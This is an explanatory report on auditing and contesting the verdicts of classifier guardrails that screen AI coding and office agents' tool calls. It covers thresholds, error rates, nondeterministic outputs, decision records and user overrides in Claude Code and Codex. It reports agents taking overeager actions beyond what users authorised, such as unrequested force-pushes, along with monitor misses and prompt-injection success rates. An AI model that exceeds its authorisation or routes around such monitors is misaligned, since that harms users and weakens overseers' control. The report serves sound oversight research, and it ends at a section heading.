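# Auditing and contesting the decisions of probabilistic guardrails on AI agents

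## What is a guardrail decision, and what does auditing or contesting it involve?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses outside tools, such as a file store, a web browser or an email account, to work through a task step by step. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short structured request that names the tool and gives the details it needs, and ordinary software around the model carries out the request. A guardrail is a check outside the agent that receives the tool call before it runs and returns a verdict, which allows the action, blocks it or refers it to a person. Coding agents now commonly have guardrails. A classifier of this kind is the default on four subscription plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. OpenAI offers a similar reviewer for its Codex agent.

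In a hypothetical case, an employee in a company's finance department asks an office agent to send the March payroll spreadsheet to the company's outside accountant. The payroll tax filing is due the next day. The agent finds the file, writes a covering note and issues a tool call to send the email with the spreadsheet attached. The accountant changed firms in February, so their new address is missing from the company's list of known contacts. The guardrail blocks the email and returns a written rationale: the message would send staff data to an unknown outside recipient.

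Whether that block was a mistake depends partly on what information the guardrail had. The guardrail in *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, receives the user's original instruction, the current state of the interface and the proposed action. It then allows the action or blocks it as unrelated or unsafe. After a block, the agent gets brief feedback and proposes another action from the same state. If it runs out of attempts, the task fails. A guardrail with inputs like these would have no evidence that the accountant had moved, so its block could be reasonable and still stop a legitimate email.

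### From score to verdict

Many guardrails are classifiers, models that sort inputs into classes. The classifier estimates how likely an action is to be harmful, and a separate rule determines what to do based on that estimate. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a guide from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, compares these steps to estimating the chance of rain and deciding whether to take an umbrella.

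Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, show how this works when the classifier is itself a language model. Their model answers "safe" or "unsafe", and the software looks at the raw numbers, called logits, that the model assigned to those two words at the start of its answer. Writing the logits as $z$, the score is

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

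and the verdict is "unsafe" whenever the score is at or above a threshold $\tau$. Suppose the payroll email produces logits of 1.2 for "unsafe" and 0.7 for "safe". The score is then about 0.62. Wang and Li give 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 as sample thresholds. The first two would stop the email and the last would let it go, with no change in the email or the model.

The block therefore depends on both how the model was trained and which threshold someone chose, and a person who disputes it may object to either. Small conventions also matter. Wang and Li's rule treats a score exactly on the threshold as unsafe, while the Keras library puts it in the negative class, according to Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*. Wang and Li also call their threshold of 0.3 "low", although it is the strictest of their three settings, so a record that kept only the word could easily mislead a later reader.

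By contrast, a fixed rule such as "Block any attachment to an address outside the contact list" gives the same answer to the same email every time, and anyone can read the rule and check whether it applied. It is also crude, because it stops the accountant's email and would allow a leak to a listed address. Some systems combine fixed rules with a model. In *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026), a rule stage that takes a tenth of a millisecond looks for forbidden tools and dangerous patterns, such as a command that deletes whole directories. Calls that pass it, apart from those to tools on a known-safe list, go to a small language model that the developers trained on 273 labelled examples. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) write in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that, compared with traditional security, their model-based reviewer "sacrifices determinism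 for expressivity".

### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a harmless action that the guardrail blocked. A false negative is a harmful action that it allowed. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) supplies real counts, from a test of whether guardrails respect permissions. These are the results for one language model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 1,181 inputs built around the authorisation engine OpenFGA:

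| | Allowed | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden action | 258 (false negatives) | 178 | 436 |
| Lawful action | 645 | 100 (false positives) | 745 |
| Total | 903 | 278 | 1,181 |

The false-negative rate is the share of forbidden actions that got through, 258 of 436 or 59%. The false-positive rate is the share of lawful actions that the model stopped, 100 of 745 or 13%. A person whose email was blocked would want to know a third figure, the share of blocks that were wrong, which here is 100 of 278 or 36%. That share depends heavily on how common forbidden actions are. If only one action in a thousand were forbidden and both error rates stayed the same, 100,000 actions would produce about 41 correct blocks and 13,400 wrong ones. Published error rates are therefore of little use for judging an individual block unless the mix of traffic is published too.

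A guardrail's false-positive rate can depend on whether referrals to a person count as positives. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, found that one guardrail's rate was 11.70% when referrals counted and 1.51% when only blocks did. A guardrail can also fail to answer. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, another configuration hit its output limit on six inputs, five of them lawful. The organisation running the guardrail has to decide beforehand whether no answer means allow or block.

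### Three meanings of "stochastic"

People call these guardrails stochastic, or probabilistic, and they can mean quite different things by it.

They may mean that the verdict is a judgment under uncertainty. A score of 0.62 expresses doubt about the email, but the calculation may be repeatable, so that the same email scores 0.62 on every run. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (Cooper, Frankle and De Sa, 2022) defines a process as non-deterministic if the same inputs can produce different outputs, and as stochastic if probability theory can also describe how the outputs vary. A guardrail that always gives the same email the same score is not stochastic under this definition.

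Random sampling does meet that definition. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every candidate token (a word or piece of a word), and software usually draws one of them by chance. If the email guardrail drew its one-word answer with the probabilities above and ignored the threshold, it would block the email in about 62 runs of 100 and allow it in 38. Two runs would disagree 47% of the time ($2 \times 0.62 \times 0.38$). A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token.

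That should end the variation, but in practice it often doesn't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation to the way computers add numbers. They round as they add, so the order of addition can change a sum. Adding 0.1 to a very large number and then subtracting the large number gives 0, while subtracting the large number from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds the numbers for any one request. Most services lack batch invariance, the property that a request's numerical result does not depend on what else the server is processing. The email's score can therefore shift slightly depending on other users' requests. With a threshold of 0.5, a tiny shift wouldn't change the decision for a score of 0.62, but it might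 for a score of 0.5001.

Cooper and colleagues describe a trained model as deterministic and attribute the randomness to training, where running the same code twice can produce two models that score the same loan applicant differently. But a language model on a busy server can also give different outputs for the same input. Their main recommendation, to look at the whole distribution of possible outcomes as well as the one that occurred, still applies. For the payroll email, that means asking whether the guardrail blocks such an email nearly every time or one time in ten. The flip rate, the share of repeated, identical inputs on which the verdict changes, measures this.

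Raza, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), in *TRiSM for Agentic AI*, warn that randomness in model output hinders traceability, verification and compliance auditing. I think this treats separate problems as one.

Chance makes a guardrail's decision hard to repeat, but people can still record it, just as they can film a lottery draw to show which balls came out.

### Four meanings of "auditable"

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents lists auditability among ten principles and says that an agent's decisions and actions must remain "reconstructible and verifiable by authorised parties ...". This is a demanding standard, and a vendor who calls a guardrail auditable may be offering much less.

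Auditing a guardrail decision requires, at minimum, that the system logged it, for example by recording that the guardrail blocked an email at 15:42. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) distinguishes such logs, which help developers find faults and are not guaranteed to be complete, from evidence that an outsider can use long afterwards.

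Reconstruction goes further, establishing from stored records what the guardrail received, which rules applied and how the guardrail reached its verdict. For the payroll email, that requires the tool call as it reached the guardrail, the policy (the written rules, prompt and settings) in force that day, the model version, the score of 0.62 and the threshold of 0.5. A decision record is everything stored about one verdict. Tallam's version also includes the chain of people and agents whose authority the action relied on, and whether downstream systems carried out the verdict.

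*Brain API* (2026) compares an ordinary admission log with its own decision record, using six questions that an auditor might ask after the fact, such as whether the system admitted a request and why it rejected each alternative. An auditor could answer two of the questions from the log and all six from the decision record. The comparison somewhat favors the new system because two of the questions concern alternatives that an admission checker never receives, as the paper acknowledges. But the log alone also isn't enough to reproduce the decision, and that gap matters for any guardrail.

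Re-execution means running the guardrail again on the stored input. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) distinguishes this from reconstructing a decision under the policy that governed the original request, because the two "answer different audit questions". A rerun tests the system as it is now. In Tallam's design, re-evaluating the recorded request against the recorded policy clauses reproduces the decision, because the engine that applies them is deterministic. Rerunning a language-model guardrail is not guaranteed to reproduce its decision, so if a rerun allows the payroll email, the record of the original block may still be accurate. If the provider has since withdrawn the model, nobody can do the rerun.

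Finally, an auditor may want to judge whether the verdict was right, which no record of the guardrail's workings can settle alone. A log of the test in the table above would show 903 allows and 278 blocks, and the 258 wrong allows would look just like the 645 correct ones. To tell them apart, the auditor needs facts from outside the log. In the email example, these are whether the accountant had moved and whether the employee had authority to send the file. A guardrail might pass every other test in this group and still give the same wrong verdict on the same email every time.

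### What contesting adds

To contest a decision is to challenge it before someone who can examine the grounds and change the outcome. An audit, by contrast, can be completed without the knowledge of the people affected. Dignum, Michael and colleagues argue in *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* that contesting a decision takes more than an explanation of it. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest, in addition to regulation of whole systems. They model this right on due process, the legal guarantees of a fair hearing. Whoever already has such a right in law, due process is a good guide to what a working challenge needs.

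Contesting a decision first requires notice. *Challenging the Machine*, which is about US government decisions, treats understandable notice as a constitutional requirement. With agents, this requirement is easy to miss because the guardrail's message may go only to the agent. The office agent could respond to the block by sending the covering note without the spreadsheet, and the employee might find out only when the accountant called.

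The employee also needs a reason specific enough to answer, such as "unknown outside recipient" rather than "blocked by policy." Given the first reason, the employee can reply that the accountant has moved.

Contesting a verdict also requires a reviewer with the authority to reverse it. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) reports the legal scholar Almada's view that, at a minimum, users and third parties must be able to seek human intervention effectively. It also recounts a survey by Myers West of people in dispute with online platforms, in which 245 users chose not to appeal, some because they did not know how and others because they expected no reply. A low number of appeals is therefore weak evidence that a guardrail's blocks are sound.

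The last step is a remedy. Releasing the email is enough if the review takes ten minutes. If the review ends after the tax deadline, the company may also have to deal with a penalty and add the new address so that April's payroll goes through. Wrongly allowing an email is harder to remedy, because nobody can recall a spreadsheet from a stranger's inbox.

The parties to such a dispute want different things. The agent's user, here the finance employee, wants to get the work done. The deploying organisation chose the policy and perhaps the threshold, and is harmed by both leaks and lost work. The guardrail's provider may be the only party that can say which model version ran, and has some reason to keep its settings secret from people who would use them to evade the check. The action also affects the staff on the payroll sheet, who may well prefer that it stay blocked. An appeal by the employee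 can therefore go against the staff's interests without their knowledge.

Third parties harmed when a guardrail wrongly allows an action are in the weakest position to contest the decision. If the address had belonged to a fraudster, a lender might later have issued a loan in a stolen name. The lender would have no reason to suspect that a guardrail had examined the email, and a review process that starts only when someone complains about a block would never reach the case.

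## How do deployed guardrails decide on agents' actions, and what do they record?

Whether anyone could trace that email later depends partly on what the guardrail's software recorded. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published how their coding agents' guardrails make decisions and what data they store. These agents mostly run shell commands and edit files, but uploading a file to an unfamiliar server raises much the same question as emailing a payroll spreadsheet to an unfamiliar address.

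### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and the company worried that many had stopped paying attention. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether to approve these actions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the mode as a research preview on one business plan. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on August 14, 2026, and on October 22 Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would follow the next week.

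An action passes through a fixed order of steps, and the first one that applies settles the matter. Anthropic's November documentation gives the order, which has a few exceptions:

1. Rules that the user or the organisation wrote allow the action, block it or put it to the user.
2. Claude Code approves actions that only read, and edits to files in the working directory, apart from protected files such as its own settings.
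3. Everything else goes to the classifier, which in practice means mostly shell commands and network requests.

When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends any allow rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, because such a rule would let the riskiest commands bypass the classifier.

The classifier is itself a language model. In Anthropic's engineering account it works in two stages. First the model answers with a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to err towards blocking. A "no" lets the action run. After a "yes", the model gets the same input again with a different final instruction, which asks it to reason carefully, and the second answer is the verdict. Anthropic measured the errors on three sets of actions:

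| | False positives, 10,000 real tool calls | False negatives, 52 real overeager actions | False negatives, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The tool calls came from Anthropic's own employees. An action is overeager if the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The second stage cuts wrong blocks from about 850 to about 40 per 10,000 harmless calls, but it also lets through more of the harmful calls. The 17% corresponds to nine actions out of 52, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 9% to 30%. 6.6% of 52 isn't a whole number of actions. Anthropic doesn't explain the figure, but it may have averaged over repeated runs.

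In most of the cases Anthropic examined where the classifier allowed an action it should have blocked, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not asked for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a repository. An auditor reviewing such an error would therefore need the user's messages as well as the command.

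Anthropic published newer figures in August. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward. Anthropic warns against reading these as miss rates on real traffic. In a separate study with human testers, auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands. Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found that 2.4% of the auto mode sessions and 6.3% of those with manual approval involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. That comparison is weaker evidence than a controlled test, because the two groups may have been doing different work.

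The August post gives no new false-positive rate, but it reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, which uses auto mode, contain at least one denial. The classifier has changed since Anthropic measured the 0.4%, so the published error rates may no longer apply. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default. By September, according to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, it scored actions on an internal severity scale in most sessions instead of writing an explanation.

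### What the classifier receives

The classifier originally received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't argue the classifier into a bad decision. It removes tool results, such as the contents of files and web pages, because hostile instructions usually enter through them. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier was worse at catching overeager actions when it also saw the prose and tool results. It caught harmful actions most often when it saw only tool calls, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

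The payroll email illustrates a drawback of this design. Suppose the accountant had written in February to announce the move, and the office agent had looked up that message before sending the spreadsheet. Auto mode's classifier would receive the new address in the tool call but not the message explaining it. A reviewer who read the agent's full transcript would see that message and could easily mistake the block for carelessness.

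Claude Code now also sends the classifier the project's standing instructions, from a file called CLAUDE.md, and the current state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work. It leaves out read-only lookups. An organisation can attach a short note to a tool result for the classifier, for example that a query ran on a test database. The classifier treats such a note as unverified in most setups, according to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*.

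The classifier's input can also shrink during a session. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes, but it rereads that instruction from the conversation at every check. Claude Code shortens long conversations, and Anthropic warns that this can remove the instruction. The classifier might then allow the same push it blocked earlier.

### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's Codex starts in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files the agent can change and whether it can reach the network. Actions within those limits need no review, but the agent has to request approval for anything outside them. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a setting that sends these requests to a second Codex agent instead of the user. This reviewer returns a verdict and a rationale.

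The reviewer sees more than auto mode's classifier does. It gets the exact action under review and a compact transcript with the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also make read-only lookups, though it rarely does. In the payroll case, it might well have seen the accountant's message about the move, and might have allowed the email for that reason.

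Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the reviewer's workload with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. These proportions depend on how an organisation sets up its sandbox.

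They also report that the guardrail approved 99.1% of a sample of requests from March 2026 that users had approved. This measures agreement with users, and would imply a false-positive rate of 0.9% only if the users had been right every time. That is doubtful when people click through most prompts. By Anthropic's more recent count, Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts.

OpenAI tested its reviewer on synthetic harmful actions. The reviewer denied 90.3% of the overeager ones and 99.3% of those that came from prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. It missed 9.7% of the overeager actions, compared with 17% for Anthropic's guardrail, but we can't tell from these rates which guardrail is better because Anthropic's 52 actions came from real sessions.

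One test, which Anthropic paid for and Trajectory Labs carried out in July, ran both systems on the same 72 prompt-injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 137 of the 720 attempts succeeded with no guardrail and 42 succeeded with Auto-review. No attempt succeeded against the Claude models under auto mode, but only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without any guardrail. The Claude result therefore mostly reflects the models' own resistance and provides almost no evidence of how well auto mode's classifier catches attacks. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

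### Where the records are

Each company spreads the evidence about a verdict over several places, and some of it is recorded only if the customer has set that up beforehand. A hook is a customer's program that Claude Code runs at a set moment, such as just after a denial. Telemetry is a stream of event records that the agent sends to the customer's monitoring system. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) both use the open standard OpenTelemetry for this.

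| Record | Contents | Where, and for how long | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, list of denials | Recently denied actions | `/permissions` menu; no stated period | The user |
| Claude Code, denial hook | Exact tool call, identifiers for the call and session, reason | Wherever the customer's program puts it, for as long as the customer likes | Whoever the customer chooses |
| Claude Code, telemetry | Accept or reject, source of the decision, tool name; command text only on request | The customer's monitoring system | Staff with access to that system |
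| Claude Code, session transcript | The conversation, including tool calls | The user's machine; 30 days by default | Anyone who can open the user's files |
| Codex, list of denials | Up to 10 recent denials per thread | Codex's terminal interface; no stated period | The user |
| Codex, Auto-review transcripts | Past review sessions | The user's machine; no stated period | Anyone who can open the user's files |
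| Codex, telemetry | Prompts, approval decisions, tool results, network allows and blocks | The customer's monitoring system | Staff with access to that system |
| Codex, compliance logs | Codex activity | OpenAI's Compliance Platform; no stated period | Enterprise and education customers |

The transcripts hold the most context, and Claude Code's disappear soonest. By default, it deletes them after 30 days, a limit set by `cleanupPeriodDays`. If the payroll dispute came up in May, a transcript from March would normally be gone. tsukuboshi (2026) learned of the limit only after looking for an old conversation and finding it deleted. Willison (2025), who had 379 megabytes of transcripts on one machine, published a setting that delays their deletion for 274 years. Anthropic notes that the files are unencrypted, so keeping them longer leaves more confidential text on the machine.

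Security teams also use these records. OpenAI's security team has an AI agent that reads Codex logs after an alert, including the original request and the approval decisions, and passes its analysis to people. Anthropic's *Monitoring* describes how Cowork, another Claude app, exports prompts, API requests, tool use and errors to administrators on Team and Enterprise plans.

### Reasons, and blocks without a verdict

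The reason Claude Code gives users for a block changed during 2026. In September, most sessions showed the fixed text "Blocked by classifier". By October, Anthropic's documentation described a more useful reason, the name of the rule the classifier matched, such as "[Data Exfiltration]" or "[Production Deploy]", and a command that prints the full rule. From the rule's name, the finance employee can at least tell that the block concerns where the data is going, but not which fact about this email triggered the rule. Codex's reviewer writes out its rationale, which Codex passes to the agent.

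Claude Code also blocks an action when the classifier gives no verdict, because its answer is unreadable, a separate safety check refuses the request, or the model is unavailable. In the first two cases, it doesn't notify the user or add the action to the list of denials. The denial hook still runs, and its reason field starts with "Auto mode could not evaluate this action" or, when the model was unavailable, reads "Classifier unavailable". An organisation that uses the hook to count blocks would need to separate these from real verdicts, or an outage would look like a rise in dangerous behaviour.

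Codex also separates timeouts from denials, and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action is unsafe. After a denial, it instructs the agent not to pursue the same result by another route.

### Allows leave less evidence than blocks

Claude Code records much less about the actions its classifier allows than about those it denies. The denial hook receives the exact tool call and the reason for the denial, and the Anthropic reference lists no equivalent hook for allowed actions. Other hooks run before and after nearly every tool call, so an organisation can log all actions, but their input fields don't include the classifier's verdict.

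Telemetry includes a `tool_decision` event, which records whether Claude Code accepted or rejected a call and where the decision came from. The classifier is not among the possible sources. The closest is "config", which covers automatic decisions based on fixed rules, the current permission mode or whether the tool is inherently safe. Anthropic states that the event doesn't show which of these applied, so an auditor who finds an accepted command marked "config" can't tell from that event whether a model examined it. Other events show when a session switched into auto mode, which narrows the possibilities, and a shared identifier links the `tool_decision` event to the transcript. Anthropic warns that the transcript's format changes between versions and that any release may break the link.

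The two-stage design adds to the problem because the model produces only one token when it allows an action at the first stage, which leaves no reasoning to store. In Anthropic's test, the first stage allowed most harmless calls. An auditor investigating a wrongly allowed action would often find only the action and the user's messages, and would have to guess why the model allowed it.

Codex probably keeps more about the actions it allows, because the reviewer writes a rationale with its decision and Codex saves transcripts of its Auto-review sessions. Its telemetry also includes approval decisions and what the network filter allows and blocks. But the list that users can open contains only denials. In OpenAI's snapshot, that list would hold 7 actions, and the 713 approvals would be found only in the transcripts or telemetry. The 9,280 actions inside the sandbox were not reviewed, so there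 was no review to record.

### Scores, models and prompts

Neither company documents a way for customers to store a score for each verdict. Auto mode's classifier scores actions in most sessions, but the denial hook has no field for the score. In the payroll example, the employee would learn that the email was over the threshold, but not whether it scored 0.51 or 0.99. OpenAI describes its reviewer as giving a verdict and a rationale, and mentions no score.

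Claude Code's debug log can show which model made a decision, but only if someone turned the log on before the disputed action. The log names the model in each request that Claude Code sends to the classifier. In many sessions, however, Anthropic's server now reviews actions as part of the agent's own model request, and the log then has no such line for those actions. The documented default doesn't prove which model ran either, because Claude Code uses another if the default classifier model is unavailable.

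Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* that Codex's telemetry attaches the application version and the active model to every event. The active model does the user's work, and the reviewer may be a different model. In April the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting.

The rules are easier to get. Claude Code has a command that prints the rules in force, including the customer's additions, and OpenAI publishes its default policy in Codex's open-source repository. But the rules can change between versions. Before version 2.1.211, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode generally allowed the agent to push code only to its working branch, to branches it had created and, for routine changes, to the main branch. From that version on, it allows pushes to almost any branch of the repository. The same push could therefore get a different verdict after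 an update, and rules printed today wouldn't explain a block made under an earlier version. An auditor who knows which version of Codex was running can look up that version's default policy, but would still need the organisation's own changes to it.

### Overriding a block

Both systems let the user object when the guardrail blocks an action, but the guardrail can block it again. In Claude Code, the user can open the list of denials and mark an action for retry. Claude Code then sends the agent a message saying it may try again. A customer's hook can trigger the same message automatically, but according to Anthropic's reference, this doesn't reverse the denial.

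The user's own statement of consent is usually what changes the outcome. It has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" isn't enough, but naming the branch as well can clear the block. Such an approval normally covers one action, and it can't override the rules Anthropic calls hard denies, which include the built-in rule against data exfiltration. If that rule had caught the payroll email, the classifier would be designed to keep blocking it whatever the employee said about the accountant. The employee would have to leave auto mode and approve the email by hand, or send it personally. Knowing which rule caught an action can therefore help the user decide whether to try explaining.

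After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic's engineering account described Claude Code as ending an unattended run if nobody was available to ask, but according to the November documentation, it blocks the action and lets the agent continue. Codex interrupts the agent's current turn after three consecutive denials, or ten in the last fifty reviews in that turn.

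Codex's override is narrower and leaves a clearer record. The user types `/approve`, picks one of the recent denials and approves that exact action for one retry in the same context. Codex inserts a marker telling the reviewer that the user has explicitly approved the action, then sends the action back for review. The reviewer can still deny it if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of block. OpenAI lets an enterprise replace part of the policy, and the enterprise's version takes precedence over the user's. In the payroll case, the company could decide in advance that no employee may override a block on staff data. The employee would then have to persuade whoever wrote the policy to allow the action.

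## Why can the same action receive a different verdict?

If the company's security team sends the blocked payroll email through the guardrail again, with the same policy and conversation, the guardrail may allow it. A random draw may come out differently, or the server may be busier and round its sums differently. The provider may also have changed the model or its instructions in the meantime. The team can't tell from the two verdicts alone which of these happened.

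### Random sampling

A guardrail that samples a one-word answer makes a single random draw. If it reasons before deciding, it makes hundreds, and an early draw can influence the rest. The guardrail will probably block the action if its reasoning starts with the unknown address, but may allow it if the reasoning starts with the employee's request.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured the effect of sampling on four small open models, none of which was acting as a guardrail. Larsen sent each model 876 harmful requests at several temperatures, with five random seeds (starting points for the random draws) at each temperature. Another model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. At temperature 1, the label changed at least once across the five seeds on 12.6% to 23.6% of requests, depending on the model. At temperature zero, it still changed on 4.9% to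 12.0%. A few of these changes were labelling errors, but most of the instability at temperature zero needs an explanation other than sampling or labelling error.

### Rounding and the order of addition

At temperature zero, the model makes no random draw, so its answer can change only if the probabilities change. The probabilities can change because computers keep a limited number of digits. Thinking Machines gives the example of a format that keeps three digits, which would store the sum of 1230 and 23.4 as 1250 instead of 1253.4.

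This is why the order of addition mattered in the earlier example with 0.1 and a very large number, here $10^{20}$:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

Writing $10^{20} + 0.1$ exactly takes 22 digits, but a standard 64-bit number holds only about 16, so the computer loses the 0.1 as soon as it adds it in the calculation on the left. Less extreme sums lose digits too. Thinking Machines added eight numbers whose true total is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results, all close to zero.

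### Why server load changes the result

Rounding alone would not make results differ if the computer always added numbers in the same order. Thinking Machines ran one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip, and all the results were identical to the last bit. This counts against a common explanation for the changing order, which is that the chip runs thousands of calculations in parallel and they finish in an unpredictable sequence.

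The order of addition depends on the size of the batch. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on the chip. Suppose a kernel has to add 100 numbers for each request. If many requests are waiting, each of the chip's cores can add one request's 100 numbers one after another. If there are only a few, most cores would be idle, so the kernel may split each sum into five groups of 20, add the groups on separate cores and combine the totals. Both methods are sound, but they round at different points.

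The server would give the same output again if it received exactly the same set of requests, but the finance employee controls only one of those requests.

To measure this effect, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, which run more slowly, all 1,000 completions were identical.

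Both birthplaces are correct, so 80 different texts don't necessarily give 80 different answers. A guardrail's rationale could vary just as much while its verdict stayed the same. But a longer text gives noise more chances to change a token. *MarginGate* (2026) reports that changing the batch size altered the next token at 0.3% to 1.3% of steps in five open models, counting only the steps before two runs had diverged. If the rate were 0.5% at every token and each token were independent, a one-token verdict would change in 0.5% of cases, while a 200-token rationale would diverge somewhere in 63%.

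Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, studied whether a model refuses a request, which is closer to a verdict. In three small models, batch size changed the automatically scored label on 0.51% of safety tests. When Kadadekar read 63 of the apparent changes, only 17 were real, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. The others were scoring errors, which can occur when, for example, a refusal is merely reworded. Kadadekar then reran 55 cases in which the score had changed, and 22 changed again with standard kernels but none did with batch-invariant kernels. This is good evidence that batch size can cause such changes, but that they are rare. In a follow-up with 15 models, the rate ranged from zero to 2.39%, and about two thirds of the changes were from complying to refusing.

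A quick test can miss the effect of batch size. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small model on texts of different lengths. At 512 tokens, batch size made no difference. At 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the numbers at more than half of the steps, while a batch of 32 changed nothing. A security team that tested only 512-token inputs would conclude that its guardrail was repeatable.

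### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large language models divide each layer into smaller networks called experts. A router scores the experts for every token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts.

Rounding can have larger effects in these mixture-of-experts models, because the router either picks an expert or doesn't. If two experts are almost tied, a change in the last digit can send the token to a different one, which may change the output a lot. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) notes that the choice can then differ between runs or between machines. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) compared how a training program and a serving program routed the same text. About 10% of the routing choices differed, and 94% of tokens went to a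 different expert in at least one layer. These figures show how sensitive routing is, but the rate between reruns is probably much lower, because two programs differ more than two runs of the same one.

Other people's requests can also affect routing directly. Some models limit how many tokens an expert may take from a group. As *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) explains, tokens from different requests then compete for the available places, so the model is deterministic for a whole batch but not for any one request in it. Another customer's request could take a place that would otherwise have gone to part of the payroll email. Exact arithmetic wouldn't prevent this. But not every mixture of experts has this problem. For example, changing the kernels was enough to make Qwen3-235B's 1,000 completions identical.

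### Changes the customer doesn't see

The guardrail may have changed between two runs that are weeks apart. InfoQ (2025) reported that three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. The effects looked like normal variation at first, and heavy load did not cause any of them.

In spring 2026, users again complained about worse answers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes that affected Claude Code and two related products. The changes did not affect the API, through which developers call the model directly, so a customer who tested the model that way would not have detected the problems.

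Hardware can also affect the verdict. *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence* (2026) cites earlier work that found that outputs differed depending on the version of a graphics chip and the number of chips used. Moving a guardrail to newer machines could therefore change a close verdict even if the model and the policy stayed the same.

Customers can often pin a model, which means asking for one fixed version. But a provider can change the software that runs the model without changing the version name (Ayyagari, 2026, *Pinned and Still Unstable*). Two records with the same model version are therefore weak evidence that the same system produced both verdicts.

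### Why small shifts matter only near the threshold

The payroll email's logit for "unsafe" was 0.5 higher than its logit for "safe", which gave the score of 0.62. With a score threshold of 0.5, noise would have to close that whole gap to change the verdict. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared requests run alone with the same requests in a batch of 32, the largest shift in the gap was 0.086. A shift of that size would move the email's score to about 0.60 or 0.64, and the guardrail would still block it.

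Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also sorted 32,640 token predictions by the gap between the two leading tokens. Only 1,405 had a gap below 0.05, and all 62 predictions that changed were among them.

The number format affects how close to the threshold a score must be for its verdict to change. Those results were for float16. In bfloat16, which keeps fewer digits, one shift in a thousand was 0.375 or larger. Out of an equal number of predictions in each format, 320 changed in bfloat16, 45 in float16 and none in the more precise float32. Suppose the email's guardrail used bfloat16 and a threshold of 0.7, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.85. The email would normally go through, but a shift of 0.375 in the wrong direction would block it. The test model was very small, so the shifts in a commercial guardrail could differ.

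This calculation applies to a guardrail that takes its verdict from a single token. If the model reasons first, a near-tie between tokens anywhere in the reasoning can change the reasoning that follows and the verdict, even if the final verdict would not have been close.

### How often two runs disagree

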